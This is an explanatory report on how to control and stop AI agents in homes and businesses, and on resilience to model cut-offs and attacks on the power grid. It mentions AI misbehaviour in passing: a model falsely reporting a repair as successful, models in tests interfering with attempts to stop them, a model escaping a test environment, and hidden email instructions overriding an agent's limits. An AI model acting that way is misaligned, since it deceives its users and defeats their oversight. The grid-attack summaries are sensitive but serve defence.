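According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a user can refuse an agent's action in a connected app, allow it once, or allow it along with future low-risk actions on the same account. Some personal accounts also have an "Always allow" option, which stops the repeated requests. For workplace agents, actions that change data need approval by default, but some apps let the person who builds the agent choose "Never ask".

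Choosing "Always allow" for a smart lock removes the protection that the off-switch game relies on, which is a person's chance to refuse an action before the agent takes it. The setting suits actions such as reading the weather or dimming a lamp. Using it for these also reduces the number of requests, so people are more likely to read the important ones.

xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, a guide to its Grok Bot, suggests telling the agent in the request itself what it may do and where it must stop. The guide's list of actions that need explicit limits includes purchases, deletions, changes to permissions and accepting legal terms. It is a good list, but a limit written in a request is only text, and a hidden instruction in an email may override it. The lock, bank or hub should ask for confirmation through its own app, which the agent can't operate. The message should also give the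 details, such as "Unlock the front door for five minutes", because "Continue with the task?" doesn't tell the user what they are approving.

American users approve a Dot's purchases through a service called ChatGPT Wallet, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). A separate card with a low monthly limit would also cap the loss if someone approved the wrong purchase. The hub can let the agent set the heating to any temperature between 17°C and 22°C and ask a resident about any other temperature, provided the agent isn't an administrator of the hub.

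The devices and the hub should produce the log, rather than the agent. If GPT-5 mini had written the log after its false report about the television plug, the log would have shown a successful repair. A separate thermometer in a freezer provides a further check.

### What each way of stopping leaves running

There are several ways to stop an agent, and all of them leave something running.

| Way to stop it | What may keep running | Who can use it |
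|---|---|---|
| Stop the task in the agent's app | Its other tasks, and any rules it has stored in the hub | The account holder |
| End the agent's process | Stored rules, copies on other computers, and logins it can use again if it restarts | The computer's owner, or the provider if the agent runs in the cloud |
| Cut off its AI model | Scripts and rules that work without the model | The model provider, or a company that controls the agent's connection to the model |
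| Revoke its logins | Stored rules, and access to any system the owner forgot | Whoever administers each account |
| Disconnect the home from the internet | A cloud agent's emails and payments, or a local agent's control of devices | Anyone who can reach the router |
| Cut the power | A cloud agent's work elsewhere, and devices with batteries | Anyone who can reach the plug or fuse box |

An owner who deletes an agent can easily miss the rules it stored in the hub. If the agent set up a rule to turn off the heating at eleven every night, the hub will keep running it after the agent is deleted. To find such rules, the owner needs a hub that records which account created each one.

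Revoking a login may also take time to work. Some systems check only whether a token is genuine and hasn't expired, so they keep accepting a revoked one-hour token until the hour is up. An agent that sent a command every eight seconds, roughly the time HearthNet needed for a whole request, could send 450 in that hour. For locks and payments, the owner should choose systems that check for revoked tokens on every command, or use tokens that last only a few minutes.

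A Dot runs on OpenAI's computers, so its user can't stop it by unplugging anything. *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes a new screen on which users can watch a Dot's tasks and stop them. To clear what a Dot has retained, users have to delete it. The screen helps the account holder, but the person left without heat may be the account holder's partner, child or tenant.

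A simple solution is to connect the agent to the home through its own small computer. Anyone in the building can then unplug that computer without shutting off the router, the hub or the lights. This works only if the agent has no other path to the devices, such as a login to the lock manufacturer's cloud. The owner can test it by unplugging the computer and then asking the agent to turn on a lamp.

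In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to stop them. An agent should therefore have no administrator rights over the hub, the router or the computer it runs on, and should not be able to delete its own logs or create new logins. These precautions also help if the agent is obeying a stranger, or has misunderstood its task and keeps restarting it.

If an agent does something dangerous, the people in the building should first use the control on the affected device, such as the thermostat's dial or the emergency stop. They can then unplug the agent's computer and revoke its logins from a phone the agent can't use, starting with payments and locks. Next, they should save the log, look for stored rules and check what the agent has bought, sent or deleted. They should delete the agent last, because deleting it may also delete the evidence.

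Stopping an agent can also do harm if the home has come to depend on it. Everything essential should keep working without the agent, and the household can test this by occasionally switching it off for a day.

### The stop products of late 2026

Companies with hundreds of agents can't unplug them one by one. On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike, whose faulty update had crashed millions of computers two years earlier, launched a product called AI Kill Switch. CrowdStrike said in its press release that an authorised administrator could terminate an agent, keep it from restarting and cut off its access to the company network, and that the system would log each action.

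*CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, at launch, CrowdStrike's product could block an agent's access to its AI model through a gateway, a server that passes requests on to the model. The company was still developing controls for employees' computers, cloud systems, logins and browsers, and gave no date for when the product would be able to end an agent's process on a computer. Blocking the model stops an agent from planning its next step, but a script it has already started may continue. The block would not affect an agent that reaches its model without using the gateway, for example through an employee's private account.

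TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* compares CrowdStrike's product with similar ones from other companies. Straiker's product can suspend an agent, take it offline or revoke its access to particular tools and data. JetStream Security's can disable one agent without disturbing the rest, and Trust3 AI's can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level. Unlike blocking the model, revoking access to tools also stops scripts that rely on them. Analysts quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) warned that only extensive use in live systems would show whether CrowdStrike's product works.

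Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objected in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that stopping an agent is easy compared with knowing which one to stop, doing it in time, and proving afterwards what the agent did. Mitiga sells tools for detecting attacks, so it has an interest in this argument, but a simple calculation supports it. If an agent sends a harmful command every ten seconds, and the security team needs 20 minutes to notice and 5 minutes to stop it, the agent sends 150 commands. If a new product cuts the stopping time to 5 seconds, the agent still sends about 120. If the team instead notices within 2 minutes but still takes 5 minutes to stop it, the agent sends 42.

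The calculation changes when nobody is at work. Straiker's chief executive, Ankur Shah, told SecurityBrief that opening a support ticket is no answer to software that keeps running outside business hours. If an alarm goes off at 3 a.m. and nobody can stop the agent until 9 a.m., the agent sends another 2,160 commands, however quickly the problem was detected. Parnes is right about companies that can already stop an agent within minutes. A company that can't should fix that first, which may only require giving the person on call the right to revoke logins.

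Stopping agents automatically would save time, but false alarms make this difficult. If a company has 1,000 agents and one goes wrong each day, a detector that catches 99% of bad agents and wrongly flags 1% of good ones would stop about ten good agents for every bad one. This is a nuisance when the agents write reports, but stopping one that runs a cold store could spoil the food. An automatic stop could instead block only payments, deletions and changes to access, and let the agent continue its other work until a person has looked at the alarm.

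Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner quoted by Slashdot, compared a kill switch to an emergency brake and said it might not reverse messages already sent, systems already changed or payments already started. This is another reason to ask for confirmation before such actions, because confirmation protects the company even if nobody detects the problem.

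A product for stopping AI agents gives whoever controls it an off-switch for every agent in the company. An attacker who took over its console could disable the agents that watch for intruders. Stopping hundreds of agents at once should therefore require approval from two people, like a mass wipe of laptops, but one administrator should be able to stop a single agent.

Some lawmakers want a similar switch for the models themselves. The Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Slashdot. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* reports that California Governor Newsom has told a panel of experts to consider a kill switch for advanced AI systems. Such a switch could stop a dangerous model everywhere within minutes, but it would also stop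 every agent that runs on the model, including those working properly.

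## Preparing for a cut-off by a model provider or a government

Even without a Kill Switch Act, the US government has already shut down AI models. On Friday 12 June 2026 it used export law against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and within hours Anthropic had withdrawn its two newest models from customers worldwide.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. They are the same underlying model. Fable was on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

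A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. in Washington (11:21 p.m. in Paris). According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to two of its AI models, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, including some Anthropic employees.

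Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Customers who used them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud also lost access, so buying the same model through another vendor did not protect them. Anthropic's older models kept working.

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, but David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave one in public, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He also said that the administration wanted Fable back on sale as soon as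 possible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account, in which the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor software flaws that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic argued that no company could release a new model if every such bypass led to a recall. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic's own later tests supported its claim about other models, and it says that Commerce Department researchers also found its safeguards extremely strong.

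The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, while the order applied to foreigners from every country. When someone abroad sends a question to a model, the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) stay on the company's servers, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June. In July, a senior Commerce official told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). One department could therefore, by itself, cut off access to a model that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people.

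Some of the about 200 organisations to which Anthropic had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, kept access to it. The security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco confirmed that they still had access, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Reports differ on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that the agency lost access, while Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* reports that it was invited but never got access.

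On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed off until he withdrew the controls on 30 June, and general access returned from 1 July. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

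Anthropic restored access to Fable with a new filter, so any business that ran agents on it needed to test them again. The filter blocks the reported bypass more than 99% of the time, but it also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

A government can also cut off one customer while leaving a product on sale to others. The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. It claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on the territory of its 125 member states, whatever the suspect's nationality. The United States and Israel are not members and reject that claim. In February 2025, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, President Trump signed an order that lets the US government sanction people who work on such cases.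 The order called the court's efforts a threat to US national security. The court called later sanctions an attempt to obstruct justice.

The first person sanctioned was the prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that he had lost access to a Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. But in a statement included in Digi.no's Norwegian news report *Trump vil straffe flere dommere i ICC*, Microsoft referred to a process that led to "the sanctioned official" being disconnected from its services.

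These statements are compatible. Microsoft accepted that somebody had disconnected Khan and denied only that it had cut off the court. It did not say whether it or the court's own administrators had closed the account. Khan lost access either way, but the difference matters to anyone tracing control. If the administrators closed the account because they feared US penalties, the sanctions worked without any action by Microsoft.

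Sanctions also affected officials' private lives. According to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*, banks cancelled the credit cards of Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, including one issued in the Netherlands. She also began losing Amazon and Google services, and the voice assistant Alexa stopped responding to her. A household that needs Alexa to turn on the lights would have been unable to do so. Companies have a strong reason to cut off more than the law requires, because a violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Justice Info article *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

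On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the court and its members had not addressed US concerns, and that Washington had left them time to negotiate. At the same time, the Treasury issued four licences that let some dealings continue. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* sets them out:

| Licence | What it allows | When it ends |
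|---|---|---|
| 13 | Existing contracts, salaries, rent, insurance and members' contributions | 7 April 2027 |
| 14 | Internet and telephone services, business software, cloud storage and cybersecurity | No stated date |
| 15 | Pension payments | No stated date |
| 16 | Care of nine named detainees | No stated date |

Licence 14 lets US technology companies keep serving the court for now. Peter Harrell, a scholar at Georgetown University quoted by Cybernews, thinks Washington wanted to avoid giving Europeans another reason to stop buying American technology. However, none of the licences covers a judge or prosecutor who is personally under sanctions. A US company may therefore run the court's email system but may not provide an account to a sanctioned judge who works there. OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) gave officials whom the US sanctioned in August 2026 only 30 days to wind up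 their dealings.

The court had prepared by backing up evidence, paying salaries several months ahead and making new arrangements for banking and health insurance, according to Reuters reports quoted by Cybernews, Justice Info and Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026). In October 2025 it also announced that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, open-source software from a company owned by the German state. Moving the evidence to other software is harder than replacing Office, because prosecutors store and search it with several American products, including one under a five-year contract worth $2.5 million.

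### The Pentagon's fear of a remote off-switch

The US military has worried that a model provider could cut it off. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first company to put an advanced AI model on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything lawful, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that fire without human involvement. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered its products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

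Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports the Pentagon's argument that it could not rely on a supplier that might "pull the plug" over its views on AI safety. Anthropic replied in a court filing that it could not monitor, control or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The Pentagon could also test the model before deploying it, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*.

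At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that, leaving aside the question of a kill switch, the military would soon need a newer model and Anthropic would decide how to train it. The government's lawyer added that the company might well introduce new restrictions. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a customer who doesn't trust a supplier can stop buying from it without calling it a security threat.

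On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing military tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that they were legally irrelevant. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing.

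A California court had reached the opposite result in August under a different law, which requires an "adversary" to be involved. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that both rulings can stand because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The ban on Pentagon work therefore remains, but it does not cover the rest of the federal government. After the ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review.

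### Where the model runs

If Anthropic's description is right, it could not have cut off the Pentagon's copy of Claude the way it cut off Fable for everyone. A provider can immediately stop a model whose weights are on its own servers, but it can't reach a copy on a customer's isolated network. The provider still decides what the next version will do.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it immediately | Who controls later versions |
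|---|---|---|
| Provider's servers | The provider | The provider |
| A cloud company's servers | The cloud company, and usually the provider | The provider |
| The customer's isolated network, under a contract | The customer | The provider |
| The customer's hardware, with an open-weight model | The customer | The developer, though the customer can keep or modify the old one |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. A government can still give orders to anyone under its power, but a business in Lyon that has downloaded a model can't lose it because of an order to a company in California.

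The US government wants to protect itself from such a cut-off. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, quotes a presidential memorandum from early June 2026 directing national security agencies to make sure no company can disable, or alter without approval, an AI system that US forces depend on. Hendrix notes that a week later the government made Anthropic cut off allied governments.

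### Finding out what a cut-off would stop

Few households need a backup AI model, because they can go back to switches and dials. A business that uses a model to answer customers or run several buildings has more to prepare.

Preparation starts with a list of suppliers, including the model provider, the cloud company, the login service, the bank and the insurer. The list should record the country where each supplier is registered, the country of its parent company, and where it does much of its business. The International Criminal Court stopped using Axa, a French insurer, because Axa also operates in the United States, according to The Week's *America's war on the ICC*.

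Two providers in the same country may become unavailable at the same time. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A business that had moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in June would still have depended on the same government's permission for the newest models. Employees' nationalities may also matter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of AI users.

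Next, the business ranks what it does by how long each function can be down. For a company that manages rented flats, the ranking might look like this:

| Function | Longest acceptable interruption | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Door entry, frost protection, fire alarms | None | Run them without any AI model |
| Sorting urgent repair requests | 1 hour | A phone number and a person on call, then a standby model |
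| Booking contractors | 1 day | Standby model |
| Invoices | 1 week | Standby model or temporary staff |
| Monthly energy reports | 1 month | Wait |

Without a ranking, a company may pay to protect everything, or protect whatever its loudest department asks for.

### Choosing and maintaining a standby

The cheapest standby is an older model from the same provider. It would have been enough in June 2026, since the order named only two models. It is useless if the provider goes bankrupt, closes the customer's account or has to obey sanctions against the customer. A second provider helps with bankruptcy and account closure, but it helps with sanctions only if it is outside the reach of the government that imposed them.

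An open-weight model on the company's own computer protects against all of them, but it needs suitable hardware and someone who can maintain it. If each weight takes up 4 bits, or half a byte, a model with 27 billion weights needs 13.5 gigabytes, plus some working memory. One good graphics card can hold that. Qwen3.8-27B, which is this size and did well at repairs in the simulated home, may be good enough to book contractors but not to check a complicated lease. The company should download the model now, along with its licence and the software that runs it, because a download page can also disappear.

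A standby model is little use without the company's data. A weekly export should include customer records, the instructions given to each agent, the rules stored in the building's hub and a list of device settings. The company should keep the copy in ordinary file formats, in an account with a different provider and a separate login. It should test the backup every quarter by restoring a few records, since the files may be empty or unreadable. Under EU law, a cloud customer can't be required to give more than two months' notice before switching providers.

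A contract can also set notice periods for the provider's own decisions. Customers can reasonably ask for 90 days' notice before the provider retires a model or closes an account, except in an emergency, and 30 days to collect their data afterwards. No contract can delay a government order, and such an order may take effect without notice. The court received 180 days for its general dealings, but Anthropic received none. The contract should therefore also require the provider to tell customers about an order the same day and stop charging for what it can't deliver.

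### Running a switch-over drill

Nobody knows whether a standby works until the company has depended on it for a day. A drill can go like this:

1. Choose a normal working day, and tell the people who would deal with an emergency.
2. Disable the main model's login instead of merely asking staff not to use it. Hidden uses will then show up as failures.
3. Measure how long it takes before each function works again.
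4. Give the standby ten old tasks with known answers, including two that it should refuse or pass to a person.
5. Check that payments, door openings and changes to access still need confirmation.
6. Restore the main model and look for tasks that both models did, or that neither did.

The refusals and confirmations need particular care because a new model may interpret the same instructions differently, and staff in a hurry may give it broader access than the old one had. The resulting mistakes could range from a nuisance, such as ordering the same boiler part twice, to a danger, such as letting a stranger into a flat.

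At least one drill should begin late on a Friday. The June letter reached Europe close to midnight at the start of a weekend, when an organisation's only employee with the password to its standby system might well have been asleep or travelling.

### What a 19-day outage would cost

All the figures in this example are invented. A company manages 900 rented flats, and its AI model sorts repair requests, books contractors and prepares invoices. Each working day without the model costs the company €4,000, made up of €1,500 for temporary staff and €2,500 in late payments and lost business. An outage from the evening of Friday 12 June until 1 July lasts 19 days but includes only 12 working days, so it costs €48,000.

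Suppose any standby takes one working day to bring into use. After that, an older model from the same provider avoids 90% of the daily loss, a second provider's model 85% and a small local model 60%. With the second provider's model, the company loses €4,000 on the first day and €600 on each of the other eleven, or €10,600 in all.

| Standby | Yearly cost | Cost of the outage | Saving in the outage | Yearly chance of an outage at which it pays |
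|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €48,000 | – | – |
| Older model, same provider | €2,000 | €8,400 | €39,600 | 5% |
| Second provider | €8,000 | €10,600 | €37,400 | 21% |
| Local open-weight model | €15,000 | €21,600 | €26,400 | 57% |

The last column is the yearly cost divided by the saving. Most of the yearly cost is staff time for testing and drills, not the price of the model. The older model is worth having if such an outage is likely once in 20 years, but the second provider is worth having only if one is likely about every five years. For this company, a local model for all three functions is hard to justify on financial grounds alone. The company could still run one for urgent repairs, where a missed gas leak would do far more harm than a late invoice.

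The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If each day without the model cost €20,000 and the standbys cost the same as before, the three percentages would fall to about 1%, 4% and 11%. The time needed to switch also matters. If an unpractised team took five days to bring in the second provider's model, the outage would cost €24,200 instead of €10,600, which is a good reason to hold the drill.

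Nobody can confidently estimate how likely such an outage is, because the June order was the first time the US had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. More government cut-offs may follow. In July, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked a startup, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported. The threshold leaves out shorter failures, which are much more common. A company that can switch to its standby within an hour will probably do so several times a year.

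### Europe's response and the cost of independence

The main European legal tool is the Blocking Statute, a 1996 law that can forbid companies in the EU from complying with certain foreign sanctions. Belgium has called for its use to protect the International Criminal Court (ICC), and the Netherlands has asked the European Commission to prepare it, according to Gulf News' *US sanctions on ICC*. The European Parliament urged the same on 25 November 2026, by 438 votes to 168. Parliament also proposed reducing Europe's dependence on foreign payment and digital services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urged to shield global justice system from rising foreign pressure*.

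The Commission had not decided by 4 December. In Anews' *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions* (2026), Commissioner Michael McGrath said that diplomacy was continuing and pointed to a recent notice telling European companies to keep serving the court. The Commission may have good reason to hesitate, because if it activates the statute, a Dutch bank that also does business in New York could face a European penalty for dropping the court and an American one for keeping it. The statute also cannot make a company in the United States provide a service that US law forbids. It would help most where European companies cut people off out of caution.

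The alternative is to depend less on American technology, and the usual objection is that Europe can't afford full independence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have about 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to Cybernews. Replacing them would mean building data centres and software and retraining staff, while American competitors keep improving their products. Even a small move can be slow. In early 2026, months after the court announced its change, it was still working with Microsoft. Its member states had refused for years to increase its budget, and a former registrar told Justice Info that this had harmed its IT security.

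The objection is a good argument against full independence, but few organisations need full independence to keep working through a cut-off. In the invented company, the heating and doors work without a model, invoices can be delayed by a week, and a second provider costs €8,000 a year. Buying only European products could even increase the risk if they are less secure or all come from one supplier. A European government can also order a supplier in its own country to cut off service.

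Some dependencies are too large for any one customer to fix. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, can't use any Visa or Mastercard and can't order online if an American company handles part of the transaction. A business can't build its own card network the way it can keep a spare AI model. Guillou argues that only a European response would have enough economic weight.

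## Judging whether control over many homes and workplaces amounts to dangerous power

Sanctions have cut off a small number of officials so far. Whoever holds an off-switch in millions of buildings could harm far more people. Switching many appliances at once can disrupt the power grid, even for people who own none of them. A ruler or a company could also use the switches against opponents, and few employees would be in a position to refuse. Both kinds of harm take several steps, some of them hard.

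### A million heat pumps

Electricity supply and demand have to match from second to second. In Europe the current alternates 50 times a second (50 Hz), and large generators turn in step with it. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Their heavy rotating parts release energy as they slow, which gives reserves a few seconds to respond. The fast reserves cover deviations of up to 0.2 Hz on either side of 50 Hz, according to the *System Defence Plan* (2022) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Beyond that, other protection has to act. At 49 Hz, automatic equipment starts to disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid (load shedding).

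One million heat pumps drawing 3 kW each use 3,000 MW, which is the sudden loss that EU rules require the operators of continental Europe's grid to plan for. It is roughly equal to two of the grid's largest nuclear reactors failing together. That figure is now the minimum for the operators' reserves. Since December 2025, Regional Group Continental Europe's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019) has included a method for sizing reserves based on the probability of different imbalances.

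An attack on a million heat pumps is less dangerous than the match between the two numbers suggests. An attacker can only turn on heat pumps that are off and turn off those that are running, so if half of the million are running on a winter evening, the largest single jump in either direction is 1,500 MW. The grid should also survive a loss of 3,000 MW. Earlier research cited in *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) found that pushing the frequency down to 49 Hz takes 2 to 3.5 times the fast reserve, depending on total demand at the time. With a reserve of 3,000 MW, that means 6,000 to 10,500 MW, or 2 to 3.5 million heat pumps if all are off beforehand and 4 to 7 million if half are running. Reaching 49 Hz would cause power cuts in some areas, and a general collapse only if the protection failed.

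The same sudden change in supply or demand disturbs a smaller grid more. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) describes how Sweden lost 2,130 MW of generation in April 2023 after a maintenance failure. The frequency fell to 49.3 Hz within eight seconds, but reserves and emergency imports stopped the fall well above 48.8 Hz, where load shedding starts in the Nordic grid. Sweden's flexible resources, such as batteries, heat pumps and car chargers that companies can adjust remotely, totalled an estimated 1,747 MW in 2025. Switching all of them once would therefore have been a smaller shock than the 2023 loss, which the grid survived.

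Myrén and colleagues still concluded from their simulations that this capacity might be enough to disrupt the national grid. An attacker can switch devices more than once, for example by raising demand, waiting for the reserves to produce more power, and then making batteries add even more. Switching a battery from charging at 5 kW to discharging at 5 kW also changes the balance by 10 kW. The estimate for 2030 is 8,000 MW, but more than half of that is in hydrogen plants and only 1,800 MW is in heat pumps and car chargers.

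Many devices can also switch at the same time without an attacker. When Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested how AI agents prepare a home for a power cut, an agent scored best by charging the car as much as possible. This is sensible for one home, but if a million homes with 7 kW chargers did it after the same storm warning, they would add 7,000 MW of demand when the grid might already be in trouble. A random delay of up to an hour in each home would limit the increase to under 120 MW a minute.

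### What simulated attacks have found

In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) assumed an attacker had already taken over many air conditioners and water heaters, and simulated switching them all on at once. They used a very simplified model of the western North American grid, with only 315 MW of demand. A 30% jump in demand made all the model's generators disconnect within ten seconds. To cause that jump in a grid of this size, an attacker would need about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 electric water heaters.

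A much smaller jump can overload power lines, because operators can't choose which lines the extra electricity takes. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, 1% more demand (210 MW, or about 210,000 air conditioners) made some lines fail. Their load moved to other lines, which also failed, until 263 lines were out and 86% of demand had no supply. The same 1% jump in a model of the 2004 grid took out one line and cut off nobody. More of the lines in the 2008 model were heavily loaded beforehand, which may explain part of the difference. Counting an attacker's devices therefore isn't enough to predict the damage. Soltan and colleagues cautioned that their cascades might be worst cases, since they had left out some of the grid's protection.

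*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) includes grid protections in its model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 connection points. The paper doesn't name the grid, at the operator's request.

| Sudden rise in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (823 MW) | About 820,000 | Frequency falls from 60 to 59.875 Hz, and no more lines overload |
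| 10% (8,227 MW) | Over 8 million | Load shedding cuts 5% of demand within three seconds, and the grid stabilises |
| 30% | About 24 million | Frequencies diverge in different parts of the grid, and load shedding starts |

The largest attacks could split the grid into separate islands but did not black it out completely. Huang and colleagues thought the Polish result suggested a model that broke the basic operating rule that a grid must survive the loss of any one component. Texas, for instance, keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve in case it loses several nuclear units together, while 1% of its peak demand is only about 700 MW. An attacker could try repeatedly to use up the load shedding, but each round would also disconnect some of the attacker's devices.

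Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) then found a way round this protection in *MaDIoT 2.0*. They confirmed that attacks spread evenly over a grid mostly fail, but in their simulations an attacker who switched devices only in the weakest areas, at a well-chosen time, succeeded far more often. The protection disconnected customers evenly across the grid, which doesn't cure a shortage in one place. Attacks succeeded much less often when it first disconnected customers where the voltage was falling fastest. Criminals with a random collection of hacked devices may not have enough of them in the right area, but a manufacturer already has its customers' addresses, and so does anyone who takes over its servers.

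Operators can also leave more spare capacity on their power lines. In *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks* (2019), Soltan and colleagues calculated how to run the generators in a model of the New England grid so that no line would overload if an attacker changed demand by up to 8% at any location. With the better of their two methods, generation cost at most 2% more. That is a small price for protection against a large blackout, though customers would pay it every day.

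The danger also depends on how many devices are in use. According to *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (2025), an earlier study of car chargers in New York City found an attack infeasible with the number of electric cars at the time. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2025), a study of the British grid, points out that the government has to know how much load is dangerous before it can decide which companies to regulate. The British guidance uses a threshold of 300 MW, which 100,000 heat pumps can reach. Britain's grid is smaller than continental Europe's, so it makes sense for its threshold to be lower. A regulator should also act well before a company could cause a blackout on its own.

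### Solar inverters

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. If many inverters stop at noon, the grid is short of power just as if demand had jumped. About 600,000 rooftop systems producing 5 kW each supply 3,000 MW, but they supply nothing at night.

Germany faced the risk of a mass shutdown without any attacker. Its old grid rules required solar inverters to switch off when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz, which was harmless while solar power was rare. By 2011 the country had so many inverters that a small rise in frequency could have switched off several thousand megawatts at once. Germany then had to change the settings on about 300,000 systems.

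More recent worries concern manufacturers' remote access. In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in some American homes during a dispute between Deye and its US distributor. Reuters reported in May 2025 that US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including mobile radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Its sources were anonymous and did not say how many devices were found or who had made them. Finding a radio also doesn't prove that anyone meant to use it for sabotage. The Deye case is better evidence of what a manufacturer can do, because owners saw their inverters stop.

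The concern extends beyond China. A 2025 study by the consultancy DNV for the solar trade association SolarPower Europe found that more than a dozen manufacturers, some of them Western, each controlled well over 3,000 MW of inverters in Europe. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would let the EU restrict suppliers from countries it considers a risk, including suppliers of electricity equipment. Replacing a Chinese manufacturer with a European one would remove one government's influence, but anyone who stole the European company's keys could still reach every inverter it had sold.

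An attack in Poland on 29 December 2025 gives some reason for optimism. Attackers broke into the control equipment of more than 30 wind and solar farms, according to CERT Polska, the national cybersecurity team. They damaged the equipment that connected the farms to the grid operator, but the farms kept producing electricity. Failing this way is valuable because the loss of remote control doesn't cut off the power.

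Grid operators need to turn some inverters down remotely on sunny days when there is too much power, so remote control can't simply be banned. A safer design lets the manufacturer read an inverter's data but not switch it, sends the grid operator's commands along a separate path, and limits inside each inverter how quickly its output can change. The manufacturer's updates must not be able to change that limit, just as a freezer's cut-out has to be separate from its controller.

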